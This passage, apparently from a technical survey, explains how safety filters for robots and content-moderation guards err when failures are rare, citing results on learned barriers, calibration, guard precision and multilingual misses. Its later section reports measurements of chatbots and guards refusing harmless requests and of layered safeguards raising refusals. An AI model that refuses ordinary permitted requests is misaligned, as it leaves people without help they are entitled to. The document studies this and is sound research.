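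The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which gives each labelled case more weight the less likely the search was to select it. In this example, the engineer could also label a random 10,000 of the remaining 990,000 cases and count every failure found there as 99. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The extra sample has only about an 18% chance of containing any of the 20 low-scoring failures, so the engineer would usually find none and conclude that there are none, while finding just one would give an estimate of 99.

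Marchant and Rubinstein improve on a fixed search by labelling in batches and using each batch to decide where to look next. Their method was at least competitive with four alternatives in six of seven tests. It still has to sample every region where a failure could occur, including those the model scores as safe. Complaints, incident reports and detectors of a different kind can help find failures there, because they don't depend on the model's score.

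## What do robots that learn from few failures show?

Safety boundaries that robots learn from recorded failures tend to be too permissive about hazards missing from the recordings and too conservative where the recordings contain no way of escape. Where the boundary falls also depends on whether the design treats unfamiliar states as safe or unsafe. These studies provide less evidence about very rare failures, because engineers usually stage failures until they make up a tenth or more of the data.

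### How a safety filter works

A robot has to act before a failure happens, so recognising failure isn't enough. A *safety filter* checks each action that a person or a program proposes for the robot and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. Engineers build one in three steps:

1. They train a classifier to recognise failure states, such as a bag's contents lying on the table.
2. They calculate which other states are *doomed*, meaning that failure will follow whatever the robot does.
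3. They program the filter to override any action that leads to a doomed state.

To find the doomed states, let ℓ(s) be the classifier's score for state s, with negative scores for failures. (Low scores mean danger here, the reverse of the convention so far.) The value of a state is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), the highest V(s′) that any action can reach}

where s′ is the state after the action. The value is the worst score along the best available path, so doomed states have negative values.

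An error in the failure boundary carries over to the boundary around doomed states. Suppose a cart approaches a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If the classifier places the wall 10 centimetres too far back, the filter brakes with only 90 centimetres left, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second.

Missing a whole kind of failure is worse. If the classifier doesn't recognise a second wall, every state that leads only to that wall counts as safe, even when the robot can no longer brake in time. False failures also affect other states. If the classifier labels an open doorway as a wall, every state from which the robot can't avoid the doorway counts as unsafe.

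Searching for the best action adds its own permissive bias when the values are only estimates. Suppose a doomed state has five possible actions, each with a true value of −1, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each action looks safe about 16% of the time. The state counts as safe if at least one action looks safe, which happens about 58% of the time.

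### Preventing spills from labelled images

Many failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe in equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for such failures that uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The world model compresses camera images into lists of numbers, called *latents*, which the filter uses in its calculations.

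The main test was whether the filter could keep a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The training data held 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one. The researchers hand-labelled only the images that showed a visible failure, so the filter had to learn which earlier movements made a spill inevitable. In a simulated task with blocks, the value calculation gave a warning at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier detected failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

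Two choices push the boundary towards caution. The training loss averages the errors on safe and unsafe images separately, which gives the two classes equal weight however rare failures are. The filter also intervenes when the predicted value falls to 0.3 or 0.4, although the theoretical threshold is 0. Nakamura and colleagues describe such a margin as common practice to allow for numerical errors and delays.

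One test used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where the correct answers were known. In about 22% of states, the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. The image-based filter missed about 1% of these unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 3% of safe ones. A filter given the car's exact position missed about 5% of unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 1% of safe ones, so the image-based filter was more cautious.

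In the block task, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The filter reduced violations from 36% of 50 runs to 20% and raised success from 64% to 80%. A rival method estimates the risk of failure, but its threshold was hard to set. Lowering the permitted risk from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations from 28% to 22% but also reduced success from 68% to 8%.

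On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues used a controller that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. It spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those 4 runs, it spilled only one sweet. The filter also did not interfere with a competent controller, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

Outside its training data, the filter missed some unsafe states and rejected some safe ones. It still worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer bag. The vision network probably recognised these as similar to the training bags, while the world model had never learned how they move. In the simulated car, a filter trained only on left turns and straight driving treated failure as unavoidable when only a right turn could prevent it.

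Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, because the world model, the classifier and the value calculation can all be wrong. How errors in one of these parts affect the safety of the whole system is an open problem.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

World models can be badly wrong about situations missing from their data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region its training data didn't cover. The model predicts images of the car jumping out of the region to safety, and a filter that relies on this prediction treats the impossible jump as an escape.

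Their remedy is to train several networks to make the same prediction and to measure how much they disagree, leaving out the random variation that the networks themselves expect. If u is the disagreement and ε a threshold, the score ℓ(s) becomes

min{ℓ(s), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. Any step with a disagreement above ε now counts as a failure, and the value calculation makes the robot avoid states that lead there.

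Like FAIL-Detect, this filter gets its threshold only from familiar recordings, which limits false alarms but not misses. Seo and colleagues tested it on a car that had to avoid a region none of its 1,000 recordings entered. With the calibrated threshold, the filter missed 5% of unsafe states and raised false alarms on 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the miss rate to 57%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the false-alarm rate to 15%. The safe recordings can't show how close a threshold is to such a steep rise in misses.

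The table gives the results of a harder simulated task, in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Each filter had 1,000 runs.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
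| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter that learned only from successes did about as well as the one that learned from known failures. Combining both kinds of information prevented more failures than using either alone, but the robot left more runs unfinished. The cruder measure counts random variation as unfamiliarity, and it stopped the robot from finishing more than a quarter of its runs.

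Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and it fell less often with the new filter than with the older one. The method can still be too permissive, because the networks can agree on a wrong prediction even when a step is familiar.

### Barriers that limit how fast danger grows

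The filters so far intervene at the last moment. A *control barrier function* can slow the robot down earlier. It gives each state a number B, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and limits how fast B may fall:

rate of change of B ≥ −γB

where γ is a positive constant. Suppose a cart's controller can set its speed directly, B is the distance to a wall and γ is 1 per second. At 2 metres from the wall, the cart may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre, at up to half a metre per second. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the learned B places the wall 10 centimetres too far back, the cart can still touch it, but only at 10 centimetres per second or less.

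Engineers often have to learn B from a fixed set of recordings because collecting more could be dangerous. But the finished filter changes the robot's movements and can take it to states that aren't in the recordings. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) therefore penalise high values of B in the states that randomly chosen actions would lead to. Other parts of the loss keep B positive in recorded safe states, so the penalty mostly lowers B in unfamiliar ones. Tabbara and Sibai compared this conservative barrier with an ordinary learned barrier and with a one-class method called an *in-distribution barrier*.

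Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, argue that conservative barriers understate the safe region. Their method works backwards through the recordings with a version of the value formula, but it takes each next state from the recording instead of searching over all actions, so it never relies on a guess about an action that nobody tried. On its own, this would make B reflect the recorded controller's poor choices as well as its good ones. The training loss therefore penalises underestimates of B more than overestimates, which pulls B towards the best recorded outcomes. A setting of 0.9, for example, penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equal overestimate. Tayal and colleagues don't rely on the single best outcome, because a lucky one could make a dangerous state look safe.

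The table combines results from both studies. In one, a simulated robot navigated using overhead images. In the other, a simulated ground vehicle had to avoid an obstacle.

| Barrier | Image navigation: success | Image navigation: collisions | Ground vehicle: unsafe runs | Ground vehicle: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% | 51% | 20 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 14% | 8% | 45 |
| In-distribution | 96% | 35% | 7% | 48 |
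| Conservative | 79% | 1% | 6% | 50 |
| V-OCBF | not tested | not tested | 2% | 55 |

The navigation figures are averages over three controllers, or two without a filter. The conservative barrier nearly eliminated collisions there, but the success rate fell from 95% to 79%. In a simpler version without images, the ordinary and conservative barriers both prevented every collision, with an average success rate of 93%.

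In that simpler version, the in-distribution barrier averaged only 6% success and still had collisions in 35% of runs. The barrier method creates synthetic unsafe examples by trying actions that would be unusual in the recordings. Tabbara and Sibai found that many of the resulting states overlapped with safe states in other recordings. Like SMOTE in the gripper example, the method had placed examples labeled unsafe among safe ones.

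A learned barrier can also leave a robot less safe than no barrier. In a simulated swimming task, where going too fast counted as unsafe, the ordinary barrier raised the average safety cost from 1.49 to 2.34. The conservative barrier lowered it to 0.59 but reduced reward by 6%.

V-OCBF had fewer unsafe runs than the conservative barrier and earned more reward, which suggests that it improved the boundary's shape rather than just shifting it. The evidence that conservative barriers understate the safe region is weaker, because by Tayal and colleagues' measure the safe region covered 93% of the space with V-OCBF, 91% with the conservative barrier and 82% with the ordinary one. Each group's method did best overall in that group's own tests, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the benefit of a good filter over none.

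### The seconds before a collision

Recordings of collisions are hard to label. A robot is clearly unsafe on impact, but a second earlier the collision may already have been unavoidable, or better steering could still have prevented it. Labelling that earlier state safe makes the boundary permissive, and labelling it unsafe can make the boundary too conservative.

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, leave the last nine steps before each collision unlabelled. Once training is under way, a second network proposes the safest action it can find for each of these states. A state is labelled safe only if that action leads to a state with a positive B that also resembles the labelled data. Otherwise, the method errs on the side of caution and labels the state unsafe.

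In a test with a real wheeled robot, a filter learned from 40 minutes of a person driving the robot by hand among pedestrians, including about 25 minutes of failed runs. The filter succeeded in 93% of 30 runs, compared with 47% for an ordinary learned barrier and 80% to 87% for three conventional navigation systems. It succeeded in only two more runs than the best conventional system.

The ordinary barrier often made the robot loop or take long detours, which suggests too much caution. Yu and colleagues blame a training rule that trains B to fit every recorded safe action, including needlessly cautious ones. Their own filter's failures all involved pedestrians who moved in ways the training data didn't cover.

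### Learning from people who stop the robot

Labelling each image by hand is slow, but Feldman and colleagues' method only needs an observer to stop unsafe runs. The state in which each stopped run ended becomes one unsafe example. The filter takes a new state's distance to the nearest unsafe example, subtracts its distance to the nearest safe one, and raises an alarm when the result falls below a threshold.

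The method uses the same unsafe examples to define the region and to set the threshold, by measuring how close each example lies to the others. With 25 unsafe examples, it can guarantee an average miss rate as low as 1 in 26, or about 4%. An alternative classifier that had to set aside ten of the 25 for calibration could guarantee no better than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

In one test, a simulated drone flew among pillars that its planner didn't know about and crashed in 52% of runs. Each run ended automatically at a crash, rather than when a human observer stopped it. Using both safe and unsafe examples gave fewer false alarms than using either alone. Safe examples alone did poorly because a new starting point could be far from every recorded flight.

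Feldman and colleagues also tested what happens when the data lack one kind of failure. They aimed for a 5% miss rate but collected data only from flights that started on one side of the room. The miss rate rose well above 5% as more of the test flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started there, the data included a few examples of each kind of failure, and the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of starting sides in the test flights.

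A miss rate measured before the filter takes control may not hold once the drone acts on its alarms. If the drone treats the learned region as an obstacle and steers around it, the remaining crashes happen outside the region, where the filter raises no alarm. With a 10% target miss rate, this approach reduced crashes only from 52% to 32% of runs, and the crashes moved to the corners of the pillars. Steering back towards a recorded safe flight whenever the planned path entered the region worked better, reducing crashes to 14%.

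For a test with a real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example when the drone flew too low over a table or through a ladder. In 30 real flights on six routes, the modified drone flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder.

### Three filters with the same miss rate

If filters have the same miss rate, the better boundary is the one that refuses fewer safe actions. Mootz and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026, with the simulated ball in a maze. A planner pushes the ball towards a goal, and a block appears in a random place in each run. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while it brakes afterwards. The three designs differ in how safety labels enter the training:

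- **Planner's latent:** the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns from its latents.
- **Joint latent:** the world model learns to predict safety labels as well as future latents.
- **Separate latent:** a second image network learns from the safety labels and leaves the world model unchanged.

Conformal calibration held all three to about 2% missed hazards.

| Result | Planner's latent | Joint latent | Separate latent |
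|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block but accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Pairs of scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Goals reached, where reachable | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The first two filters were too conservative overall but too permissive about the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, and the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The planner's latent no longer encoded the block, so its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. A different threshold would only have changed how many pairs the filter rejected.

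The *overlap* measures how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent. Mootz and colleagues sorted the recorded actions into 900 cells, each with similar latents and similar pushes. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose there are only three cells. The first holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second holds 40 safe actions and 5 hazards, and the third holds 10 safe actions and 15 hazards. To avoid every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in the second and third cells. That includes 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. The general proof adds up the cells in the same way. The classifiers in the table could distinguish actions within a cell, so they refused a far smaller share of safe actions than the overlap.

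The overlap also depends on the size of the cells and on how common hazards are. Each cell held about 107 actions on average, and 16.8% of all actions were hazards. At that rate, if a latent contained no useful information, nearly every cell would hold a hazard, and the overlap would be close to 100%. If only 0.1% of actions were hazards, its overlap would be only about 10%, because by chance most cells would contain no hazard. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence of a good latent when failures are very rare.

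The choice of latent mattered more when the target miss rate was low. At a 0.2% target, the filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, in the order of the table. At a 20% target, all three refused about 4%. The refusals also depend on the classifier. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% target even when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than with the separate latent.

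Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The filter with a separate latent kept the same success rate and prevented most of the collisions. The other filters had slightly fewer collisions, mainly because they often stopped the ball altogether. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

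*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, by Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), also finds that the visual features a network learns affect how well a safety filter works. It compared ready-made vision networks in several simulated tasks. Collision avoidance improved substantially when the networks were trained further along with the filter instead of staying fixed. A general-purpose network can leave out details that matter for safety, and the classifier that uses its output can't restore them.

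### Which way the filters err

Most of the permissive errors involved hazards missing from the data, such as stiffer bags or pillars on the other side of the room. The clearest conservative error involved an escape missing from the data, a right turn that the simulated car had never made. V-OCBF could make the same kind of error because it counts only recorded escapes. A shortage of failures mainly leads to permissive errors, because a small set of failures is likely to include fewer kinds.

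A rule for unfamiliar states can turn some of these misses into false alarms. Nakamura and colleagues had no such rule, and their filter both missed hazards and raised false alarms. Seo and colleagues count unfamiliar states as unsafe, as do Yu and colleagues, while Tabbara and Sibai only lower the scores of such states. Feldman and colleagues judge a state by its nearest examples, so a new hazard close to a safe recording can be classified as safe. None of these rules helps if the latent leaves out the hazard, because a scene with a new obstacle then looks just like a familiar one.

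Failures were not extremely rare in these studies. At least 150 of the 1,300 recordings with the bag of sweets contained a spill, 90 of the 720 Jenga recordings were failures, and 16.8% of the actions in the maze data were hazards. Researchers can collect such a high proportion of failures because a spilled bag or a fallen tower does little harm. If failures were too dangerous or expensive to stage, engineers would be closer to the case of the simulated car that had no recordings of the forbidden region. Its filter worked well only when the threshold was in the right place.

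## What does content moderation show?

Companies that filter online posts or chatbot requests add extra harmful examples to their training data, much as robotics researchers stage failures. Harmful text is much rarer in the traffic they then filter, and this mismatch mainly causes false alarms. The filters also miss harmful text unlike anything in their training data, so one filter can be too conservative about familiar topics and too permissive about unfamiliar ones.

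### Rare harm and enriched data

OpenAI sampled requests to its models and found that only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). Training and test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful examples. In HaloGuard's data, for example, 35% of the records were harmful.

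A filter that does well on such data can swamp moderators when harm is rare. Moderators care about *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. By Bayes' rule, with π for prevalence,

precision = π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe. One of the better ones, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The table shows what these error rates would mean for a million messages.

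| Prevalence | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 452,100 | 45,550 | 91% |
| 5% | 45,210 | 86,545 | 34% |
| 1% | 9,042 | 90,189 | 9% |
| 0.04% | 362 | 91,064 | 0.4% |

In the last row, moderators would read about 250 harmless messages for each harmful one. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than benchmark requests, so the real false-alarm rate may be lower. But at this prevalence, the rate would have to be about 1 in 2,800 for half of the flags to be correct.

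Tuning a threshold to make the fewest errors on balanced data makes this problem likely, because it amounts to maximising balanced accuracy. At a prevalence of 0.04%, balanced accuracy weights a miss about 2,500 times as heavily as a false alarm.

Engineers can avoid this by tuning the threshold on unselected traffic. The formula for undersampling helps less because it assumes that safe examples were discarded at random. Enriched sets often differ from real traffic in other ways, such as their sources and their definition of harm. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested guards on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. Guards trained on two other public safety sets had F-scores of 64% to 73%, compared with 79% to 84% for guards trained on ToxicChat.

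### Keeping the original mix

Training on a more realistic mix can prevent some false alarms. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 to the way people write in Taiwan. They trained it on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe. For comparison, they also trained it on a balanced set with the same number of unsafe prompts (1,168) and an equal number of safe ones. A third set, also balanced, left out the unsafe examples that a language model had generated.

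The test set had 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones. The last column of the table gives the precision, estimated with Bayes' rule, if only 1% of prompts were unsafe.

| Training set | Prompts | Misses | False alarms | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 8 | 1 | 99% | 83% |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 5 | 5 | 96% | 51% |
| Balanced, nothing generated | 1,078 | 3 | 9 | 94% | 37% |

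Balancing the training data reduced misses and increased false alarms, as the theory of undersampling predicts. The increase in false alarms looks small in the test because 20% of the test prompts were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, about half of the flags from the first balanced model would be wrong.

The original mix also improved the ranking slightly. At most levels of *recall*, the share of unsafe prompts caught, it gave higher precision than the balanced set. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.970 for the original mix and 0.950 for the balanced set. The nearly 14,000 extra safe prompts may have helped the model learn what harmless Taiwanese text looks like. According to Wang's theory, discarding safe examples does no harm only if those that remain still far outnumber the unsafe ones, and the balanced set had equal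 numbers of each.

These results are suggestive at best, because differences of three misses and four false alarms could be due to chance. Chu and colleagues call their mix natural because ToxicChat has a similar share of unsafe prompts, but they assembled it themselves, and a language model generated 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts in the full collection. One of their two sources held 21,012 different chatbot requests. People checked the 930 that automatic filters picked out and found 48 unsafe, or about 0.2% of all the requests. The safe prompts came from text that the filters had rated low in toxicity, so they were probably easier to recognise than borderline cases.

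### A case where plain training did badly

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, report that ordinary training did not work well with a similarly small share of harmful examples. They studied filters that could read a chatbot's reply as it appears and stop it if it becomes harmful. Seven chatbots answered about 6,000 prompts, producing 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the pairs were harmful, because most replies to malicious prompts were safe. The filters came close to their full performance after reading only about the first third of a reply.

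Mishra and colleagues compared plain training with five remedies:

- giving harmful pairs more weight
- copying harmful pairs
- discarding harmless pairs
- combining copies with weights
- *focal loss*, which gives more weight to examples the model finds difficult

Copying harmful pairs and discarding harmless ones raised the harmful share to 20%, not 50%. The method chosen for each of five classifiers was the one with the highest recall on held-out data, with the F-score used to break near-ties. Copying was chosen for two classifiers, and weights, focal loss and plain training were chosen for one each. Discarding was never chosen, which is consistent with the Taiwanese result.

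The number of harmful examples doesn't explain why the two studies differ. Mishra and colleagues trained on about 1,090 harmful pairs, almost as many as the 1,168 unsafe prompts in the Taiwanese data. But their examples were less varied, since all 1,535 harmful pairs in the full collection came from 509 prompts.

The difference isn't due to the model either, because both studies trained Llama Guard 3. But classifying replies was probably harder than classifying Taiwanese prompts. On replies, the trained model missed 12% of harmful pairs and raised false alarms on about 1% of safe ones. On Taiwanese prompts, the rates were 6% and 0.2%. In the theory of Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, rebalancing is unnecessary when the signal is strong but can be decisive when it is moderate. The Taiwanese prompts may be an example of the first case and the replies of the second.

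The results also depend on the choice of metric and threshold. Selecting by recall favours any method that makes the model flag more cases, even if the ranking doesn't improve. Mishra and colleagues then set each classifier's threshold to maximise the F-score on held-out data with the original mix, which can undo much of the shift that a remedy causes. Chu and colleagues instead compared their models at the default threshold, where the whole shift shows up as misses and false alarms. Neither study based its threshold on a stated judgement of how bad a miss is.

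How strictly people label examples could also affect where these boundaries fall. When two people checked the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 103 as harmful and the other marked 161.

*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of guard, which shows more clearly what happens as unsafe training examples become scarcer. The guard sorts safe and unsafe training texts into clusters and classifies a new text by its similarity to the nearest clusters of each kind. The paper sets the threshold to catch 90% of unsafe texts in ToxicChat. When the unsafe share of the training data fell from 7.5% to 5%, the false-alarm rate stayed at 11%, but at a share of 1% it was 21%. Because the miss rate was the same each time, the extra false alarms must come from the guard ranking texts less accurately by how unsafe they are, not from a different threshold. The method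 doesn't give the more common class more influence, so the likely cause is that there were too few unsafe texts to form good clusters.

### Searching for rare categories

For its 2022 moderation system, OpenAI searched its own traffic for rare kinds of harm. The system had eight categories, including self-harm and hateful threats. In each round, the current model scored a large random sample of messages, and people labelled a selection from three sources:

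- messages chosen at random
- messages with a high score in some category
- messages with a score near 0.5, where the model was least certain

Markov and colleagues compared this search with purely random selection over three rounds of about 2,000 labels each. Self-harm appeared in 0.09% of the randomly selected messages and 1.85% of those found by the search, or about 2 and 37 cases per 2,000 labels. For hateful threats, the search increased the number from less than 1 to about 13. Models trained on messages from the search improved more in every category.

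As with any search guided by a model's own scores, the labels can't be used directly to measure the share of harmful messages that a threshold misses. Harmful messages that the model confidently scores as safe are also found slowly, because only the random part of the selection picks them up.

Markov and colleagues also tested how well public and synthetic data could replace real traffic. They started with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally added 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for messages from OpenAI's traffic.

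| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With real traffic too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Hateful threats | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Synthetic data helped with hate but made little difference to self-harm, where public data had worked worst. Real messages helped in all three categories. Like the more recent results on ToxicChat, these results suggest that a guard needs examples from the traffic it will filter.

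OpenAI has since replaced this system with a moderation model built on GPT-4o, introduced in September 2024. The new model also accepts images and is more accurate in languages other than English, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says its training still combines real messages, active searching, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

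OpenAI also uses models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it, so changing the rules doesn't require retraining. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and announces similar models for others to use. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the released models. For biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to decide which content Safety Reasoner should review.

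By Bayes' rule, a second stage can improve precision because the first stage raises the prevalence of harmful messages. Suppose PolyGuard-8B screens a million messages, of which 0.04% are harmful. It sends 362 harmful messages and about 91,000 harmless ones to the second stage, where the prevalence is 0.4%, ten times the original. If the second stage catches 95% of these harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags about 344 harmful messages and 911 harmless ones, and precision rises from 0.4% to 27%. This assumes that the second stage can separate harmful from harmless messages where the first stage could not.

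### Harmless requests that get refused

Some benchmarks measure false alarms with harmless requests that contain alarming words. XSTest, for example, includes "How can I not bomb the test at school?" OR-Bench contains borderline requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Researchers use these benchmarks to test guards, which block requests, and chatbots, which can refuse requests themselves.

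*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available chatbots, most from 2025 or earlier. The table shows results for four of them on OR-Bench.

| Chatbot | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 chatbots, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of answering harmful ones. If the chatbots ranked requests equally well and differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones. Airavata refused more harmless requests than Llama and also answered more harmful ones, so it was worse at telling them apart. A benchmark with only harmless requests can't detect this and would give a perfect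 score to a chatbot that never refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with 141 prompts about biological research, therefore adds 15 prompts that a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

Adding safeguards can make over-refusal worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts how many of 100 harmless requests get no answer. Without any safeguard, the chatbot refused 8%. With a guard model in front of it, 26% got no answer, and with an added instruction that made the chatbot more cautious, 39% did. With that instruction, 86% of 400 requests from OR-Bench got no answer.

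Newer guards can do much better on some of these tests. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, which considers a safe and an unsafe reading of each request before classifying it, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A later version, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), flagged 4.0%. Both had F-scores of about 95%, so they still caught most harmful requests.

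A guard's result on one test may be a poor predictor of its result on another. Li and colleagues measured how often a guard scores an unsafe text above a safe one, where 50% is chance. On XSTest, the guard model WildGuard ranked the pair correctly 98% of the time and HoloAegis 63%. On a set of harmful requests that includes phishing and copyright violations, WildGuard dropped to 79% and HoloAegis reached 99%. HoloAegis is good at recognising requests that resemble known harmful ones, so it has difficulty with harmless requests that also resemble them.

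### How one guard makes both errors

Enriched training data can lead a guard to treat a topic as dangerous in itself. One early version of OpenAI's system could classify a text as hateful just because it contained the phrase "all immigrants". Markov and colleagues found 21 training examples with the phrase, 17 of them hateful. An early version also confidently classified "black women" as hateful. To correct this, the researchers added synthetic sentences that paired the same insults with people and with objects such as a black blanket, so that neither an insult nor a mention of the group would be enough to mark a text as hateful.

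The same reliance on familiar wording makes a guard miss harmful text that uses other words. Suppose a guard gives known threats a score of 0.9, harmless texts with the same vocabulary 0.6, threats in local slang 0.1 and everyday chat 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the harmless texts that share the threats' vocabulary and misses the threats in slang. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets those harmless texts through, but the guard still misses the slang. A threshold of 0.08 would catch the slang, but the guard would still block the harmless texts, and everyday chat would score only slightly below the threshold.

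*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both errors in eleven languages. Its harmless cases shared wording with hate speech, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to criticise it. Its hateful cases contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows results for two guard models. "Ranking" is how often the guard scored a hateful case above a harmless one.

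| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: false alarms | Misses | Ranking | PolyGuard-7B: false alarms | Misses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 84% | 61% | 1% | 87% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 59% | 69% | 16% | 59% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 54% | 57% | 40% | 54% |

In English, the two guards rank the cases about equally well, so their errors differ mostly because their thresholds differ. In Arabic and Hindi, both rank the cases only slightly better than chance, so no threshold can give good results. Native speakers judged the same cases with a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the distinctions can be learned. The guards were built to check requests to chatbots, not hate speech, but that is true in every language, so it doesn't explain why they did so much better in English.

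Measuring only false alarms can hide such failures. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a simple list of offensive words, which missed every hateful Arabic case. Its false alarms alone might suggest that it treats Arabic speakers better, since it flagged 4% of the harmless Arabic cases and 53% of the harmless English ones.

Other tests also show large differences between languages and subjects. In a test from *CultureGuard* (2025), an Nvidia guard caught 70% of harmful prompts in English but only 11% to 24% in six other languages. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current moderation model blocked only 46% of harmful medical questions, with almost no false alarms. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98%, but Llama Guard also wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. The paper suggests that OpenAI's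 training data didn't adequately cover disguised medical harm.

In Taiwan, Chu and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 58 of 133 unsafe prompts before they retrained it. About 69% of these were mock questions of a kind common on Taiwanese forums, such as how many years it would take for gay people to die out. Others used local slang for sex. Another guard, Qwen3Guard, caught most of the unsafe prompts in its strict setting but also wrongly flagged 21 safe ones, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, written as Taiwan's president.

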